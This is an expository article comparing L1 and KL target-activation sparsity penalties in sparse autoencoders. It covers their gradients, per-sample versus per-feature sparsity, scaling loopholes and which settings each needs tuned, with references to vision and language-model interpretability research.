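# Target activation penalties and L1 penalties in sparse autoencoders: what each controls and what each needs tuned

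## Sparse autoencoders and the two ways of counting sparsity

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that describes each item of data as a combination of a few features from a large set it learned in training. Computer-vision researchers used these networks around 2010 to learn features from unlabelled images. Since 2023, researchers who study the inner workings of language models have used them on a much larger scale. In both fields, training alone does not make the descriptions sparse enough, so designers add a penalty. An L1 penalty increases in proportion to total activation, while a target penalty pulls each feature's average activation toward a chosen low value. Both are called sparsity penalties, although "sparse" can mean either that few features are active on one item of data or that one feature is active on few items.

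### Encoder, decoder and the need for a constraint

An autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an input x, a list of numbers, into a list of activations, one for each hidden unit. The decoder turns those activations into x̂, a list of the same length as x. Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes (2020) define training as a search for the encoder and decoder that minimize the expected reconstruction error, the distance between x and x̂. Training needs no labels because the target output is the input itself. The sparse autoencoder literature calls a hidden unit a feature (or a latent, a neuron or a dictionary atom). A sample is one input, such as an image patch or the vector of internal activations that a language model produces at one token (a word or piece of a word).

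Copying an input is trivial unless the network is constrained. Ng's Stanford lecture notes, *Sparse autoencoder*, give the example of a patch of 10 by 10 pixels and a network with 50 hidden units. The network has to compress 100 numbers into 50, so it can do well only by exploiting correlations between pixels, and it would do badly on pure noise. With 100 or more hidden units, it no longer has to compress the input, and Bank and colleagues warn that the encoder may learn the identity function. Each feature then copies a pixel, so the reconstruction is perfect but the features contain nothing that the pixels did not.

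A sparse autoencoder uses a sparsity constraint instead of a narrow hidden layer. It can have many features, but most of them must be inactive most of the time. Ng trained 100 features on 10 by 10 patches of natural images under such a constraint, and they became detectors for edges at different positions and orientations.

Interpretability researchers have a more specific reason to want many features and few active ones. The neurons of a language model are often polysemantic, meaning that each responds to unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, describe polysemanticity as an obstacle to understanding such networks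 and give superposition as one hypothesised cause. Under this hypothesis, the network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature a direction, which is a particular combination of neurons.

If that is right, a useful description needs more features than there are neurons, so Bricken and colleagues broke a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features. A long list of numbers generally can't be recovered uniquely from a shorter one unless we assume that most entries in the long list are zero. When this works, the features are much easier to interpret than neurons. For example, one feature that Bricken and colleagues found fires mainly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that feature is active.

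Sparsity is meant to help a sparse autoencoder learn features that match real structure in the data or the model, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual training objective covers only reconstruction and sparsity. Whether the features match real structure needs its own test.

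### Exact zeros: sigmoid and ReLU units

Which features count as active depends on the encoder's activation function. The older autoencoders used the sigmoid, f(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the weighted sum of a unit's inputs plus a constant. Its output lies strictly between 0 and 1, so Ng informally defines a unit as "active" when its output is close to 1 and "inactive" when its output is close to 0.

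The rectified linear unit (ReLU) computes max(0, z), so its output is exactly zero for every negative z and has no upper limit. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) noted in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* that, before training, sigmoid units with small initial weights all output values near one half, whereas about 50% of ReLU units output exactly zero. They also noted that units in earlier networks with sparsity penalties ended up with small but nonzero activations.

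If half the features in a dictionary of 131,072 were active, each token would activate about 65,000 of them, which is far too many for a sparse description. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that a ReLU removes negative values but lets small positive ones through. These can add up to a dense description, so the training objective also needs a sparsity term.

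Which sparsity statistics are useful depends on the activation function. L0, the number of features with a non-zero activation on a sample, works for ReLU features. Sigmoid features are never exactly zero, so their L0 always equals the total number of features unless one sets a cut-off below which a feature counts as off. Average activation, the mean value of one feature over the samples, can be computed for both, but it equals the feature's firing frequency (the fraction of samples on which it is non-zero) only if activations are 0 or 1. For example, a feature equal to 0.05 on every sample has the same average activation as a feature equal to 1 on one sample in twenty and 0 on the rest.

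### The activation table

In *Sparse Filtering*, Ngiam, Koh and colleagues suggest thinking about feature-learning methods through the table of activations they produce over a whole dataset. Each row is a sample, each column is a feature, and each cell records how strongly that feature is active on that sample. (The paper swaps the rows and columns.) Ngiam and colleagues name three desirable properties of such a table.

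*Per-sample sparsity* means that each row has few non-zero entries. The literature calls this population sparsity, a term from neuroscience, where it describes how a population of neurons responds to one stimulus. For example, an image contains few of the objects that images can contain, so a vector with one entry for each possible object would be mostly zeros.

*Per-feature sparsity* means that each column has few non-zero entries. It is usually called lifetime sparsity because it describes one neuron over many stimuli. A feature that is active on only a few samples helps to tell samples apart, unlike one that is always on.

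*High dispersal* means that all features are about equally active. Ngiam and colleagues measure it by each feature's mean squared activation, which should be roughly the same across features. They do not consider high dispersal strictly necessary, but found that enforcing it prevents degenerate results in which the same features are always active. Principal component analysis, which compresses data into a few directions of greatest variation, generally lacks high dispersal because the components with the largest variance are active almost all the time.

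A table with four samples and four features is enough to distinguish these properties. Each of the three versions below has exactly four active entries. Each row of digits shows whether features 1 to 4 are active (1) or inactive (0) on one sample.

| | Diagonal | One feature active on every sample | One sample activating every feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 |
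| Sample 2 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Sample 3 | 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Sample 4 | 0 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| L0 of samples 1 to 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| Firing frequency of features 1 to 4 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 1, 0, 0, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |

The diagonal has all three properties: per-sample sparsity, per-feature sparsity and dispersal. When feature 1 is active on every sample and the other three features are dead, each row still has one active feature, so the code is just as sparse per sample, but per-feature sparsity and dispersal both fail. When one sample activates every feature and the other samples activate none, each feature fires on a quarter of the samples, as in the diagonal. Per-feature sparsity and dispersal therefore hold, but per-sample sparsity fails because the one active sample uses all four features.

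Ngiam and colleagues argue that per-sample sparsity and high dispersal together are enough to give per-feature sparsity. If every row is mostly zeros, the table is mostly zeros. If the features are also equally active, those zeros are spread about evenly over the columns, so every column has many of them. This argument is sound for on/off entries, and the always-active feature shows what happens without dispersal. It is weaker for graded activations, because features with the same mean square can have different numbers of zeros. A feature with activation 1 on all four samples has the same mean square as a feature with activation 2 on a single sample, but only the first is dense.

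Per-feature sparsity and dispersal together do not guarantee per-sample sparsity. Both hold for the table in which one sample activates every feature, but that sample is not sparse. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, give a similar counterexample, a code whose units are perfectly correlated, so that each may be quiet most of the time but all are active together. They therefore also require the code to allow accurate reconstruction. This helps in the four-by-four case, where samples 2, 3 and 4 have identical, empty descriptions, so the decoder must return the same output for all three. The table with the always-active feature has a similar defect, since all four samples share one description, although a graded feature could still carry some information in how strongly it fires. Only the diagonal table gives the decoder a different description for each sample.

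The diagonal scales poorly because it is what Foldiak and Endres call a local code, in which every item has its own unit, so N on/off units can represent at most N items. Making exactly two of four features active already allows six descriptions. Useful codes therefore have several active entries per row, and there is no obvious reason for every row to have the same number, since some samples contain more than others.

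### One average, two kinds of spread

In all three versions of the table the average L0 is 1 and the firing frequencies add up to 1. This holds for any table. Let sᵢⱼ be 1 if feature j is non-zero on sample i and 0 otherwise, with N samples and F features. The L0 of sample i is the sum of its row, Σⱼ sᵢⱼ. The firing frequency pⱼ of feature j is the sum of its column divided by N. Then

average L0 = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ = Σⱼ (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢⱼ = Σⱼ pⱼ.

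Both sides equal the number of active entries in the table divided by the number of samples, since the total is the same whether we sum the rows or the columns first. Dividing by F as well gives the fraction of all entries that are active, which equals both the average fraction of features active on a sample and the average firing frequency of a feature. Foldiak and Endres state the result in this form for on/off units, and note that the two averages can differ when the measure of sparsity is not linear in the activity.

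Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, counts active entries the same way for language models and treats them as a budget. A batch of B tokens with k active features each has kB active entries. If each of F features is active on m tokens, the total is mF. Both totals count the same entries in the same table, so kB = mF. Ayonrinde's autoencoders for the small language model GPT-2 have between 4 and 32 times as many features as the 768 numbers in each sample, with 0.8% of entries active. The narrowest therefore has about 25 active features per token and the widest about 197, while the average firing frequency is 0.8% in both.

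An average L0 of 25 can mean that 25 features fire on every token, or that 250 fire on a tenth of the tokens and none fire on the rest. It can also mean that the activity is shared among all the features, or that the same 25 are always on and the rest are dead. The average doesn't show how activity is spread across tokens (the rows of the activation matrix) or across features (the columns), which is the only difference between the two kinds of sparsity. Telling these cases apart requires the distribution of L0 across tokens and the distribution of firing frequency across features.

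### Where the two penalties come from

The L1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the activations, goes back to sparse coding, a method for finding a set of basic patterns such that any image can be rebuilt from just a few of them. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field tried three cost functions on the activations, including the absolute value, and got qualitatively similar results from all three. The patterns learned from natural scenes were localised and oriented, much like the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex.

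The target penalty comes from the restricted Boltzmann machine, a probabilistic network with one layer of visible units and one layer of hidden units that are either on or off. These networks tend to learn descriptions that are not sparse. In *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2007) added a term that penalises each hidden unit when its expected activation, averaged over the training set, differs from a low fixed target. They used a target of 0.02 in the first layer of their model and 0.05 in the second. In his lecture notes, Ng applies the same idea to the autoencoder, but suggests a target of 0.05 and uses a different formula to measure the difference.

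Ngiam and colleagues classify sparse restricted Boltzmann machines and the sparse autoencoders of that period as aiming for per-feature sparsity, and they say sparse coding is typically seen as aiming for per-sample sparsity. Foldiak and Endres instead say that a sparse coding penalty such as the absolute value constrains how selective each unit is, which is a per-feature property. In their view, it leads to few active units per sample only when combined with accurate reconstruction.

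## The two penalties and what their gradients act on

Gradient descent trains an autoencoder by moving each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the objective. A sparsity penalty therefore affects learning only through its gradient, which is how fast the penalty changes with an activation. The gradients of the L1 and target penalties are simple enough to compare term by term.

### The two objectives

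Let aᵢⱼ be the activation of feature j on sample i, with N samples and F features. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard L1 objective for language-model autoencoders. Averaged over the samples, it is

L1 objective = (1/N) Σᵢ ( ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ).

The term ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² is the squared distance between a sample and its reconstruction. The L1 coefficient λ sets how much the loss increases per unit of activation. Sigmoid and ReLU activations are never negative, so the sum of their absolute values is just their sum. Rajamanoharan and colleagues judge sparsity by L0, the number of active features, but they cannot train on it directly because it is not differentiable. L0 stays constant while an active feature's activation grows or shrinks, and jumps when the feature switches on or off.

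The target objective, from Ng's lecture notes, has the same kind of error term and a different penalty:

target objective = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² + β Σⱼ KL(ρ‖ρ̂ⱼ),

where ρ̂ⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢⱼ is the average activation of feature j, ρ is the target, β is the penalty weight, and

KL(ρ‖ρ̂) = ρ log(ρ/ρ̂) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here it compares two on/off variables, one on with probability ρ and the other with probability ρ̂. The divergence is zero when ρ̂ equals ρ, grows as ρ̂ moves away from ρ in either direction, and goes to infinity as ρ̂ approaches 0 or 1. Ng's version also halves the squared error and adds weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

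The KL formula only makes sense for average activations between 0 and 1. A sigmoid feature's average always falls in that range, but a ReLU feature's can exceed 1. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, lists the squared difference between average and target as an alternative, which works for any average. It says the KL version is perhaps more sensible for outputs that behave like probabilities. The review also says that L1 seemed the most natural choice because sparse coding used it, but that few papers on sparse autoencoders had used it by then.

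### A separate L1 coefficient for each feature

The derivative of KL(ρ‖ρ̂) with respect to ρ̂ is

−ρ/ρ̂ + (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂) = (ρ̂ − ρ) / (ρ̂(1 − ρ̂)).

A single activation contributes 1/N of its value to its feature's average. When aᵢⱼ rises slightly, the L1 penalty therefore grows at the rate λ/N, and the target penalty at the rate λⱼ/N, where

λⱼ = β(−ρ/ρ̂ⱼ + (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂ⱼ)).

The target penalty acts like an L1 penalty with a separate coefficient λⱼ for each feature, and λⱼ changes during training as the feature's average activation changes. The coefficient is positive when the average is above the target, zero at the target, and negative below it, where more activation lowers the objective. Ng's implementation adds λⱼ to the error signal of hidden unit j on every sample, in the same place an L1 penalty would add λ.

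The table gives the coefficient for ρ = 0.05 and β = 1, with the squared-difference penalty β(ρ̂ − ρ)² for comparison.

| Average activation ρ̂ | Coefficient under KL | Coefficient under squared difference | Effect on the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 | lowers its activations |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.1 | lowers them weakly |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.01 | −4.0 | −0.08 | raises them |
| 0.001 | −49 | −0.098 | raises them |

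The KL penalty pushes up a feature whose average activation is a fifth of the target about seven times as hard as it pushes down one whose average is twice the target, and the upward push grows without limit as the average approaches zero. Under the squared difference, the upward push never exceeds 2βρ, which is 0.1 here.

A feature's average activation can settle away from its target because the reconstruction error also has a gradient. Suppose that raising the average would reduce the error at a rate of 0.56 per unit. With β = 1, the two gradients cancel at an average of 0.1, twice the target. With β = 10, they cancel at about 0.053. The penalty's gradient is zero at the target, and β determines how close to the target the average settles.

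The gradient that reaches the encoder's weights is also multiplied by the slope of the activation function. A ReLU has slope 1 when the feature is active and 0 when it is not, so the average push on a feature's bias (the constant added to its weighted inputs) is its coefficient times its firing frequency p. Under L1 this push is λp, which shrinks as the feature becomes rarer. Under the KL penalty, the coefficient grows as p falls, which offsets the lower frequency. For an on/off feature with ρ = 0.05 and β = 1, the upward push is about 0.040 at a firing frequency of 1%, 0.049 at 0.1%, and close to 0.05 at one sample in a million. But a ReLU feature that never fires has slope 0 on every sample, so neither penalty can revive it, even though the KL formula gives it an infinite penalty. A sigmoid's slope is a(1 − a), which is small when the activation a is near 0 but never exactly zero.

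### Shuffling a feature's activations among the samples

For non-negative activations, the L1 penalty depends only on the features' averages. We can see this by summing over samples before summing over features:

(1/N) Σᵢ λ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ = λ Σⱼ (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢⱼ = λ Σⱼ ρ̂ⱼ.

The target penalty, β Σⱼ KL(ρ‖ρ̂ⱼ), depends only on each feature's average activation, ρ̂ⱼ. If we shuffle one feature's activations across samples, its average stays the same, and so do both penalties. By shuffling each feature separately, we can concentrate the features' activity on a few samples or spread it over all of them without changing either penalty.

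Suppose 1,000 features are each either 0 or 1, and each fires with frequency 0.05. The target penalty with ρ = 0.05 is zero, the L1 penalty is 50λ, and the mean L0 is 1,000 × 0.05 = 50. If the features fire independently, the variance of L0 is 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 47.5, so the standard deviation is about 7, and most samples have between 36 and 64 active features. If all the features fire together, L0 is 1,000 on one sample in twenty and 0 on the rest. Both penalties and the mean L0 are unchanged, but the standard deviation is about 218.

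Between these extremes, the spread depends on how strongly the features are correlated. If every pair of features has the same correlation r, the variance of L0 is 47.5 × (1 + 999r). A correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 7 to about 23. Neither penalty has a term for correlation, so neither directly controls how many features fire on a particular sample.

The reconstruction error depends on which samples a feature fires on. If all 1,000 features fire on the same samples and are off on the rest, the decoder receives only two different inputs and can produce only two outputs, which reconstruct varied data very poorly. The pressure to avoid this code is strong, but it comes from the error term. The error term also doesn't favour the same number of active features in every sample, since a complicated sample may need 90 and a plain one 10.

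### How activity is shared among features

Only the KL penalty depends on how a given total of activation is divided among features. L1 is linear in the average activations, so only their sum matters. The KL penalty is convex in each average, because its second derivative, ρ/ρ̂² + (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂)², is always positive. For a given sum, it is therefore lowest when all the averages are equal. For example, at ρ = 0.05, the KL penalty is zero for two features with averages of 0.05 each, but about 0.053β for averages of 0.09 and 0.01. The L1 penalty is 0.1λ for both pairs.

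The L1 penalty is λ for all three four-by-four activation tables. A target penalty with ρ = ¼ is zero for the diagonal table and for the one where a single sample activates every feature, but infinite for the one where a single feature is always on and the rest are dead. The target penalty therefore enforces low and roughly equal activity across features, and leaves per-sample sparsity to the error term.

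Equal activity is not always desirable. An on/off feature that fired on exactly the Arabic-script tokens in Bricken and colleagues' data would have an average activation of 0.0013. At ρ = 0.05 and β = 1, its coefficient would be about −37.5, so the penalty would push it hard to fire on other text too.

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, also give each feature its own L1 coefficient, but adjust it in the opposite direction. They compare a running mean of each feature's activation with the mean of the most active features, and penalize less active features more and more active ones less, within fixed limits. They aim to suppress spurious features without shrinking well-established ones. Because the rule further reduces the activation of less active features, they begin training with a uniform L1 penalty and phase in the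 separate coefficients later.

Because the target penalty is convex, the penalty for a feature's activation on one image also depends on how active that feature is on all the others. Ng therefore has to run the encoder over the whole training set to find the averages before computing any gradient. Bank and colleagues instead use the average over the current batch, which takes less computation but is noisy. In a batch of 50 samples, an on/off feature that fires on exactly 5% of the data has an 8% chance of not firing at all, which makes its batch average zero.

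### L1 on a single sample: a threshold and a subtraction

Under L1, the cost of an activation on one sample does not depend on any other sample. If we hold the decoder fixed and choose the activations freely, the objective splits into N separate problems, one for each sample:

minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ aⱼ over aⱼ ≥ 0.

Chaudhry and colleagues point out that this is the Lasso, a statistical method for fitting data with few non-zero coefficients. A sparse autoencoder only approximates the Lasso solution, because its encoder must compute the activations in a single pass, using the same weights for every sample. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that this approximation is hard to learn when features overlap strongly, because a small change in the input can then abruptly change the best activations.

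With a single feature the problem has an exact solution. Let the feature's decoder direction d have length 1, so that the reconstruction is a·d. The objective is

‖x − a·d‖² + λa = ‖x‖² − 2a(d·x) + a² + λa,

where d·x measures how much of the feature the sample contains. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = d·x − λ/2. Since a cannot be negative, the solution is

a = max(0, d·x − λ/2).

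Under this formula, the feature stays off unless d·x exceeds λ/2, and when it is on, its activation is λ/2 below the value that would reconstruct the sample best. This loss of activation is called shrinkage. In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' example, a feature with true strength 1 comes out as ½ when λ = 1. A ReLU encoder can produce this solution exactly, using d as its weights and −λ/2 as its bias. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) makes the general point that a rectified-linear unit with a bias acts as a one-sided shrinkage function.

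The L1 penalty subtracts the same amount from strong and weak activations, so weak ones lose a larger share. With λ = 1, an activation of 10 becomes 9.5, but one of 0.6 becomes 0.1. In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey (2024) show that, for a feature present with probability p, the formula for this amount does not depend on how often the feature fires. Their measurements on a small language model did show an effect of frequency, perhaps because real features interfere with one another. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), re-optimising only the sizes of the activations that an L1 autoencoder had selected closed 91% of its reconstruction gap.

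The value of λ depends on how the error term is written. Wright and Sharkey divide the squared error by the number of input dimensions, so the amount subtracted is their coefficient times half that number. With their coefficient of 0.002 and 512 dimensions, that amount is 0.512, about the same as with λ = 1 in the objective above.

In this solution, the number of active features (L0) depends on the content and scale of each sample as well as on λ. Suppose the decoder directions are perpendicular, so the one-feature formula applies to each, and λ = 1. A sample with strengths 2.0, 0.8 and 0.3 activates two features. If the same sample were twice as large, it would activate all three.

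Even when directions overlap, the part of the sample the solution leaves unexplained has a component of exactly λ/2 along each active feature's direction and at most λ/2 along each inactive feature's direction.

L1 still tends to produce few active features, for a geometric reason. Suppose part of a sample is a vector of length 5, made up of 3 units in one direction and 4 in a perpendicular one. Two features along those directions need a total activation of 7 to reconstruct it, whereas one feature along the vector itself needs only 5. L1 therefore favours decoder directions that match common combinations in the data, and with these directions each sample needs fewer features. However, L1 does not count active features, since one feature at strength 5 adds as much to the penalty as five features at strength 1.

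*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the L1 penalty as a budget of total activation that the features share, and treats each feature's part of the total as its share of the network's resources. This description fits because the penalty depends only on the sum of the features' average activations. But the total isn't fixed. λ sets only how much each unit of activation adds to the loss, so total activation rises if the data contain more structure worth reconstructing.

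The one-feature solution also applies to the target penalty, with λ replaced by the feature's own coefficient λⱼ: a = max(0, d·x − λⱼ/2). For a feature above its target, the penalty again thresholds and shrinks activations. For a feature below its target, λⱼ is negative, so the penalty inflates every activation, including those on samples that do not contain the feature.

### Meeting the target without firing rarely

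Both penalties depend only on a feature's average activation ρ̂, so they are the same for a feature that equals 1 on 5% of samples and one that equals 0.05 on all of them. Because activations are non-negative, a feature can reach a level t on at most a fraction ρ̂/t of samples. With an average of 0.05, for example, it can reach 0.5 on at most 10% of samples. But the average doesn't limit how often a feature is weakly active, and L0 counts any non-zero value, so a feature with a low average can still count toward L0 on every sample.

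The target penalty can fall to zero even when a feature fires on every sample. Suppose a ReLU feature has activation 1 on 1% of samples and 0 on the rest, so its average is 0.01, and the target is 0.05. Adding 0.04 to its activation on every sample raises the average to the target, but also raises the firing frequency from 1% to 100%. The reconstruction need not change, because decoders usually add a constant vector to their output, which can adjust to cancel the extra 0.04. Under L1, the same change would raise the penalty by 0.04λ per sample without improving the reconstruction.

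Rescaling a ReLU feature can also reduce either penalty without changing the reconstruction. Multiplying the feature's encoder weights and bias by a positive number c multiplies its activations by c, and dividing its decoder weights by c restores the original reconstruction. With c = ½, the feature's L1 penalty halves, and repeating the step brings it as close to zero as we like. Under the target penalty, choosing c = ρ/ρ̂ⱼ puts any live feature exactly on target. For example, a feature that fires with strength 1 on 30% of samples has an average activation of 0.3. Dividing its activations by six lowers the average to 0.05, but the feature still fires on 30% of samples. Without some limit on scale, therefore, neither penalty constrains L0 or firing frequency in a ReLU autoencoder.

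Designers close this loophole in several ways:

- **Fixed decoder length.** Rajamanoharan and colleagues, following Bricken and colleagues, hold each feature's decoder weights at length 1. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* had recommended the same normalisation for L1 in 2013.
- **A penalty that includes the decoder length.** Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, multiply each activation by the length of its decoder weights before summing. Rescaling leaves that product unchanged, so there is nothing to gain from it.
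- **Weight decay.** Ng's cost on squared weights makes very large decoder weights expensive. For a given reconstruction, it is lowest when a feature's encoder and decoder weights have equal length (leaving the bias aside). This discourages rescaling without ruling it out.

Sigmoid features cannot be rescaled freely, because their outputs lie between 0 and 1. But a sigmoid is nearly exponential when its input is well below zero, so lowering the bias shrinks all of its small outputs by about the same factor, and larger decoder weights can compensate. Rippel and Adams (2013) had a related problem in *High-Dimensional Probability Estimation with Deep Density Models*, where their deep decoder could use differences between small non-zero values and so undo the effect of sparsity. They therefore added a threshold to the encoder that sets every value below it to zero.

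Fixing the length of the decoder vectors stops the autoencoder from lowering either penalty by rescaling its activations and compensating in the decoder weights. It doesn't prevent the constant offset under the target penalty, because that offset requires no change to the decoder weights.

### When a penalty makes features sparser

In *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?* (2016), Arpit, Zhou and colleagues look for general conditions under which a penalty leads to sparse features. They define a feature's sparsity as the fraction of samples on which it is inactive. They assume that the inputs are uncorrelated, with mean zero and unit variance, and that the reconstruction errors are independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

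Because the inputs average zero, a feature's mean pre-activation (its weighted input before the activation function) equals its bias, so lowering the bias lowers the mean. The error term's gradient can oppose this decrease, but Arpit and colleagues prove that its gradient with respect to the bias is never larger than 2σ√n·‖W‖, where n is the number of inputs and ‖W‖ is the length of the feature's encoder weight vector. If the penalty's gradient with respect to the bias is positive and exceeds this bound, the next training step lowers the mean pre-activation.

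Lower pre-activations produce inactive features only if the activation function never decreases, has a slope between 0 and 1, and approaches zero for very negative inputs. ReLU, sigmoid and softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) meet these conditions, but tanh does not, because it approaches −1. A standard inequality then gives a minimum level of sparsity. For example, a ReLU feature with weights of length 1 and a bias of −2 must be inactive on at least 75% of samples.

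The L1 penalty satisfies the condition on the direction of the gradient, since it increases with every feature's average. The bound on the gradient's size is much harder to meet. For a ReLU feature, the L1 gradient on the bias is λp, where p is the fraction of samples on which the feature fires. With 64 inputs, σ = 0.1 and weights of length 1, the bound is 1.6, so a feature that fires on 10% of samples would need λ > 16. The bound is a worst case, and smaller coefficients can also work. The theorem gives the direction in which sparsity changes but not its final level, and its guarantee weakens as a feature becomes rarer.

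The target penalty fits the theorem only for features whose average activation is above the target, because the gradient changes sign below it. To make the penalty fit, Arpit and colleagues set ρ = 0. It then becomes −β Σⱼ log(1 − ρ̂ⱼ), which is nearly the L1 penalty β Σⱼ ρ̂ⱼ when the averages are small. Its gradient with respect to a feature's average is 1.05β at an average of 0.05 and 2β at 0.5, so features with higher averages are pushed down somewhat harder, and no feature is pushed up. The result therefore explains why downward pressure on averages makes features sparse, but it does not cover the upward pressure that a nonzero target puts on features below it.

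Arpit and colleagues tested their predictions on handwritten digits and small colour-image patches, using several kinds of autoencoder with 1,000 features each. For sigmoid features with the length of the weights fixed at 1, a larger coefficient steadily reduced activity. When they let the lengths vary, the trend became unpredictable for some autoencoders and differed between the two datasets, as expected if scale can offset a penalty. They measured activity as the fraction of all feature–sample pairs that were active, which does not distinguish per-feature from per-sample sparsity.

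### Rippel and Adams's objections to L1

Rippel and Adams object that an L1 penalty has the same value whether activity is spread evenly among the samples or the same units are active on every sample and the rest never are. This is true of the penalty, because L1 is linear in the averages, but the reconstruction term makes it less of a problem for the full objective. If the same k features are active on every sample, all reconstructions lie in a k-dimensional slice of the input space, so they fit well only if the data do too. Still, L1 has no term that discourages an individual dense feature, so a feature that helps on 60% of samples can fire on all of that 60%.

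They also point out that the L1 penalty alone is lowest when every sample maps to zero, so it makes some activations zero by forcing activations to be small. The one-feature solution partly supports this. L1 does shrink activations, but only by λ/2, so strong ones stay strong. The target penalty is infinite for the all-zero code, but it has an uninformative optimum of its own. If every feature equals 0.05 on every sample, the penalty at ρ = 0.05 is zero and the code contains no information. With either penalty, only the reconstruction error makes the code informative.

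To replace L1, Rippel and Adams specify a whole distribution of activations instead of an average. For each feature, they fit a Beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1) to the mean and variance of its activations, and penalise its divergence from a target Beta distribution with a sharp peak at zero. Including the variance separates the two cases that share an average of 0.05. The variance is zero for a feature that always equals 0.05, and 0.0475 for one that equals 1 on 5% of samples and 0 on the rest. They then add the same kind of penalty for each sample, computed over its features. Shuffling one feature's activations among the samples changes this second term, so their method acts directly on per-sample sparsity. It also pushes every feature toward the same distribution, which is a poor fit for concepts that differ widely in how common they are.

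Their last complaint is that L1 requires a search over values of the coefficient λ to get the desired sparsity. This is fair, since λ sets the strength of the penalty and the resulting L0 depends on the data. Bank and colleagues present the target penalty as a way to set the activation probability instead of λ. Their formula omits β, which amounts to fixing it at 1, but β still determines how far features settle from the target. Rippel and Adams's own objective has three weights, for the divergence, the reconstruction error and a further term that keeps the decoder invertible. They adjust these automatically during training to maintain a given ratio between the sizes of the gradients, but someone still has to choose that ratio.

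## What has to be tuned under each penalty

Rippel and Adams complained that an L1 penalty requires a search over values of λ. A target penalty has two settings of its own, ρ and β. Published training procedures show how people choose these settings and how often they have to retune them for new data or a wider autoencoder.

### The settings for each algorithm

Ngiam and colleagues compare feature-learning algorithms by the settings that a user has to tune:

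| Algorithm | Settings to tune |
|---|---|
| Sparse filtering | number of features |
| Sparse coding (L1) | number of features, sparsity penalty, mini-batch size |
| Sparse autoencoder (target penalty) | number of features, target activation, weight decay, sparsity penalty |
| Sparse restricted Boltzmann machine | the same four, plus learning rate and momentum |

"Sparsity penalty" here means the penalty's weight, λ for sparse coding and β for the autoencoder. Ngiam and colleagues warn that good values can vary widely from task to task and that finding them can lengthen development. They were promoting their own method, sparse filtering, and the table counts settings but doesn't measure how much each one matters.

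The number of settings to tune also depends on the optimiser. Ng's notes point students to algorithms such as L-BFGS, which set the step size automatically, so the autoencoder needs no learning rate. Researchers now train autoencoders on language models with Adam, which does need one. An L1 autoencoder today therefore has at least a width, a λ, a learning rate and a batch size. It doesn't need weight decay to stop large decoder weights from undoing the penalty, because holding those weights at length 1 prevents this without adding a number to tune.

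### A recipe for reaching a target

Hinton (2010), in *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, wrote down the working rules of a research group in Toronto. The hidden units of these machines are either on or off, so a unit's average activation is its firing frequency. The advice on sparsity amounts to five steps:

1. Choose a target t between 0.01 and 0.1.
2. Start each hidden unit's bias at log(t/(1 − t)). For a target of 0.05 this is about −2.9, the input at which a sigmoid outputs 0.05.
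3. After each batch, update a running estimate q of the unit's average: multiply the old estimate by a decay rate between 0.9 and 0.99, and give the new batch the remaining weight.
4. Adjust the unit's bias and incoming weights in proportion to q − t, multiplied by a "sparsity cost" that corresponds to β.
5. Plot a histogram of the units' average activities, and set the cost so that they lie near the target. If they cluster tightly around it, lower the cost so that it interferes less with the rest of learning.

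In step 4, the penalty has to act on the weights as well as the bias. Hinton explains that if it acts only on the bias, the bias keeps falling, which keeps the unit rarely on, while the weights keep growing, which makes the unit more useful.

The histogram is an advantage of the target penalty because it shows which way to move β without labels or a separate experiment. Weight decay is also fairly easy to set. Hinton suggests starting at 0.0001 and adjusting by factors of 2, since small differences are unlikely to matter much. For the target itself, the guide gives only a tenfold range. Hinton adds in a footnote that a target of 0.5 makes sense if the only aim is to revive units that are never active and suppress units that always are.

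### One target for every feature

Even if a histogram shows that the features meet a target of 0.05, that target may be wrong. Nobody knows in advance how often a dataset's features should fire, and there is no reason for them all to fire equally often.

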